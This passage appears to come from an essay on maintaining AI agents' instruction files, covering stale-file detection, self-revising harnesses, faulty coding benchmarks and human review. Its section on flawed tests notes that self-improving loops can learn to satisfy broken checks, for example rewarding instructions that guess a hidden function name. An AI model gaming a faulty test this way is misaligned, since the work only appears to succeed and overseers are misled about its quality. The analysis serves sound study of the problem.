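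This made false alarms rare. SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, while simple checks of every address and version gave false alarms 40% of the time. But it caught only 76% of known problems with the best of five language models, and 24% with the worst. In a scan of 49 real skill files, SkillGuard found 12 of the 22 that had a confirmed problem. It also flagged two files that the reviewers had considered sound but later decided were out of date.

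A model repaired outdated instructions much more often when it was told precisely what had changed. When Fan and colleagues told it only that a skill file was stale, it fixed the problem 10% of the time. When they gave it the failed assumption and its location in the file, it succeeded 78% of the time. It still failed in all three cases where a service had changed how users log in, because those repairs needed a new procedure, not just a new value.

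SkillGuard checks assumptions about software, so it would skip the two-point line as originally written. But the fuller entry includes a factual claim, "Scores have a standard deviation of 0.7," which a scheduled program could test by scoring the unchanged recipe five times. That would test only half the judgment, because the threshold also depends on how large real improvements tend to be. To check that, somebody has to retest changes the agents rejected.

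### Instructions that AI rewrites from its own results

Some systems let AI revise the instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model attempts a task, a second works out what helped or hurt, and a third records those lessons as short items in a shared file. Each item has counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. The method beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks.

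Small edits were important. A model using an older method rewrote its whole file at every step, and in one step the file shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without the file.

The quality of the feedback mattered too. On tasks where the agent could see whether its code ran, the method worked well without being given correct answers. When the task was to label terms in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% if the system updated its file using the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% without them. The two-point line gives unhelpful feedback, because an agent that reverts a real improvement still finishes its task normally, so the line's "harmful" counter would stay at zero.

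In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models improved their own harnesses. The system sorts a model's failures by cause, and the same model proposes small changes to address them. The system accepts a change only if the agent then solves at least as many tasks as before in each of two sets, and more in at least one. The model sees its failures from only the first set. Scores rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. The smallest gain was 3.5 percentage points, and the largest was GLM-5's, from 44.4% to 85.0%. The system also used the second set to decide which changes to keep, so that set isn't a fully independent test of the result.

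One accepted change has the software tell the agent that it appears to be stuck once it has exchanged 50 messages with its tools. Like the two-point line, this threshold fits the tasks somebody happened to test, and it might cut off useful work on longer ones. But the system can rerun its tests and replace the threshold, which no context file does by itself. These systems therefore address the fifth link, slow correction, as long as their tests measure the right thing.

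### What if the test is wrong?

This kind of loop needs a score from outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes trials in which one model submitted work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it. However, if the external check is wrong and never changes, the loop will keep getting better at satisfying it.

Self-Harness used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with tests, as one of its benchmarks. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had reported serious faults in it. Engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed and found that 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. For example, one problem's tests required a function named get_annotation that wasn't mentioned in the description. A loop scored on this problem would count a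 good solution as a failure and reward an instruction that led agents to guess the name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026. AI did much of the work in this second audit. A process using investigator agents identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Agents can evidently help find bad tests when asked to examine them rather than pass them.

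Some systems revise the grader's instructions automatically. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternates between revising the instructions of the agent that does the work and those of the agent that grades it. On a finance benchmark, it scored 96.5%, compared with 94.0% and 94.4% for two methods that kept the same initial grader. The grader's agreement with the benchmark's own preferences rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. When the working agent stayed the same, the grader hardly improved, presumably because it encountered no new kinds of mistake. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) takes a similar approach to writing and reviewing scientific papers, among other tasks. Papers by its writing agents were accepted about 1.8 times as often as the baseline's, though the judges were also AI agents.

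A loop can correct its test if it has other evidence of quality, but that evidence may also be wrong. Gao and colleagues usually used a set of labeled examples to choose which version to keep, though a variant without this step did about as well. In both cases, they measured success with the benchmarks' own evaluators and collected no human judgments.

The invented team could get outside evidence by testing whether a change helps when training a much larger model. If the loop tried some discarded changes at that scale, the results could show that the bar for keeping changes was too high. These tests would take a lot of computing time, and a person would still have to decide that performance at the larger scale is what the team cares about.

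### Trying rivals on a share of the work

A team can also set aside part of its work for methods that its instructions reject. This restores some of the variation lost in the third link. For example, some lenders approve a few applicants whom their scoring rule would turn down, because they would otherwise never learn whether such people repay.

Suppose the invented team's agents test 1,000 changes a year, 100 of which bring a real gain of about one point while the rest do nothing. On the new test, about 50 of the real improvements will show a gain of between one and two points, and a change that does nothing will almost never show a gain that large by luck. Rerunning those 50 changes would add 5% to the work, and the team would have its first five reruns after about five weeks. There is about an 83% chance that all five would show a gain of at least half a point. If the old rule were still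 right, the chance would be only about 0.3%.

The practice takes more work when the rule is right. In the first year, when scores varied much more, chance alone would have produced about 120 gains of this size. Rerunning them would have added 12% to the work, mostly to confirm what the team already believed. With that many reruns, a streak of five would also occur by chance in about one year out of five. After a streak, the team should therefore measure the variation again before deciding whether to lower the bar.

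A rival method that improves with practice needs a longer trial and its own instruction file, so that early failures lead to corrections. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, review systems that revise agents' harnesses and find that improving a single version often stalls because early choices limit later ones. Systems that keep an archive of rival versions can return to one that looked worse at the time. Letting each team choose from a shared catalogue of skill files is a less formal way to keep alternatives in use. In Almirall and Tucci's simulations, this kind of local choice preserved more diversity than copying. Comparisons between methods are less reliable under this approach, though, because teams that choose different methods probably differ in other ways too.

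### Practice without the agents

An organization can protect the skill in the fourth link by scheduling work without AI. Aviation is the usual model. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, after an analysis found that errors in manual flying had increased.

As with Casner's pilots, the researchers' thinking is probably at greater risk than their manual skill, so an exercise in judgment might help them more than copying this practice literally and running training by hand. Each researcher could receive 20 small gains from the log every month, with the scores but without the agents' verdicts, and choose which ones to rerun. It would be best not to remind them of the two-point line. If each session took an hour, six researchers would spend a total of 72 hours a year on it. The exercise would keep them practiced at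 judging results and give the team regular second opinions on its rule.

It isn't clear how much practice is enough. Neither colonoscopy study compared different amounts of unaided work, so we can't tell from them whether an hour a month would preserve any skill.

### Will anyone keep it up?

A sceptic would say that busy teams drop upkeep first, and much evidence from medicine supports this. *Finding a needle in a haystack* searched for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients. Its most common reason for excluding a guideline was that it hadn't been updated in ten years, though the general advice is to review guidelines every three. *Do guidelines influence the implementation of health programs?* found that Uganda's health ministry had no criteria for reviewing guidelines and only a vague idea of who should start a review. Districts had 2001, 2003 and 2006 versions of the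 same guideline in circulation, and 23% of the documents had no date. Willingness isn't enough either. In a 2009 survey cited by *Towards a new model for producing evidence-based guidelines*, most of 40 guideline developers supported living guidelines but considered them very labor-intensive.

The sceptic is right about any plan that treats every instruction alike. The median file in Chakrabarti's sample had 39 instructions. If each had a full entry that took half an hour to review every quarter, the reviews would take 78 hours a year, and most teams would soon stop. But many instructions are facts that software can check or rules whose purpose is obvious. If five of the 39 are judgments that could do real damage, reviewing those would take ten hours a year.

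Automatic reminders help only up to a point, because people learn to dismiss them. Attaching the review to something the team has to do anyway may be more reliable. For example, when someone on the invented team set up the larger test, the software could have blocked experiments until that person entered a newly measured standard deviation, then calculated the bar from it. This would have caught the problem on the first day. It would also have required a few extra training runs, and someone in a hurry could still have typed in the old 0.7.
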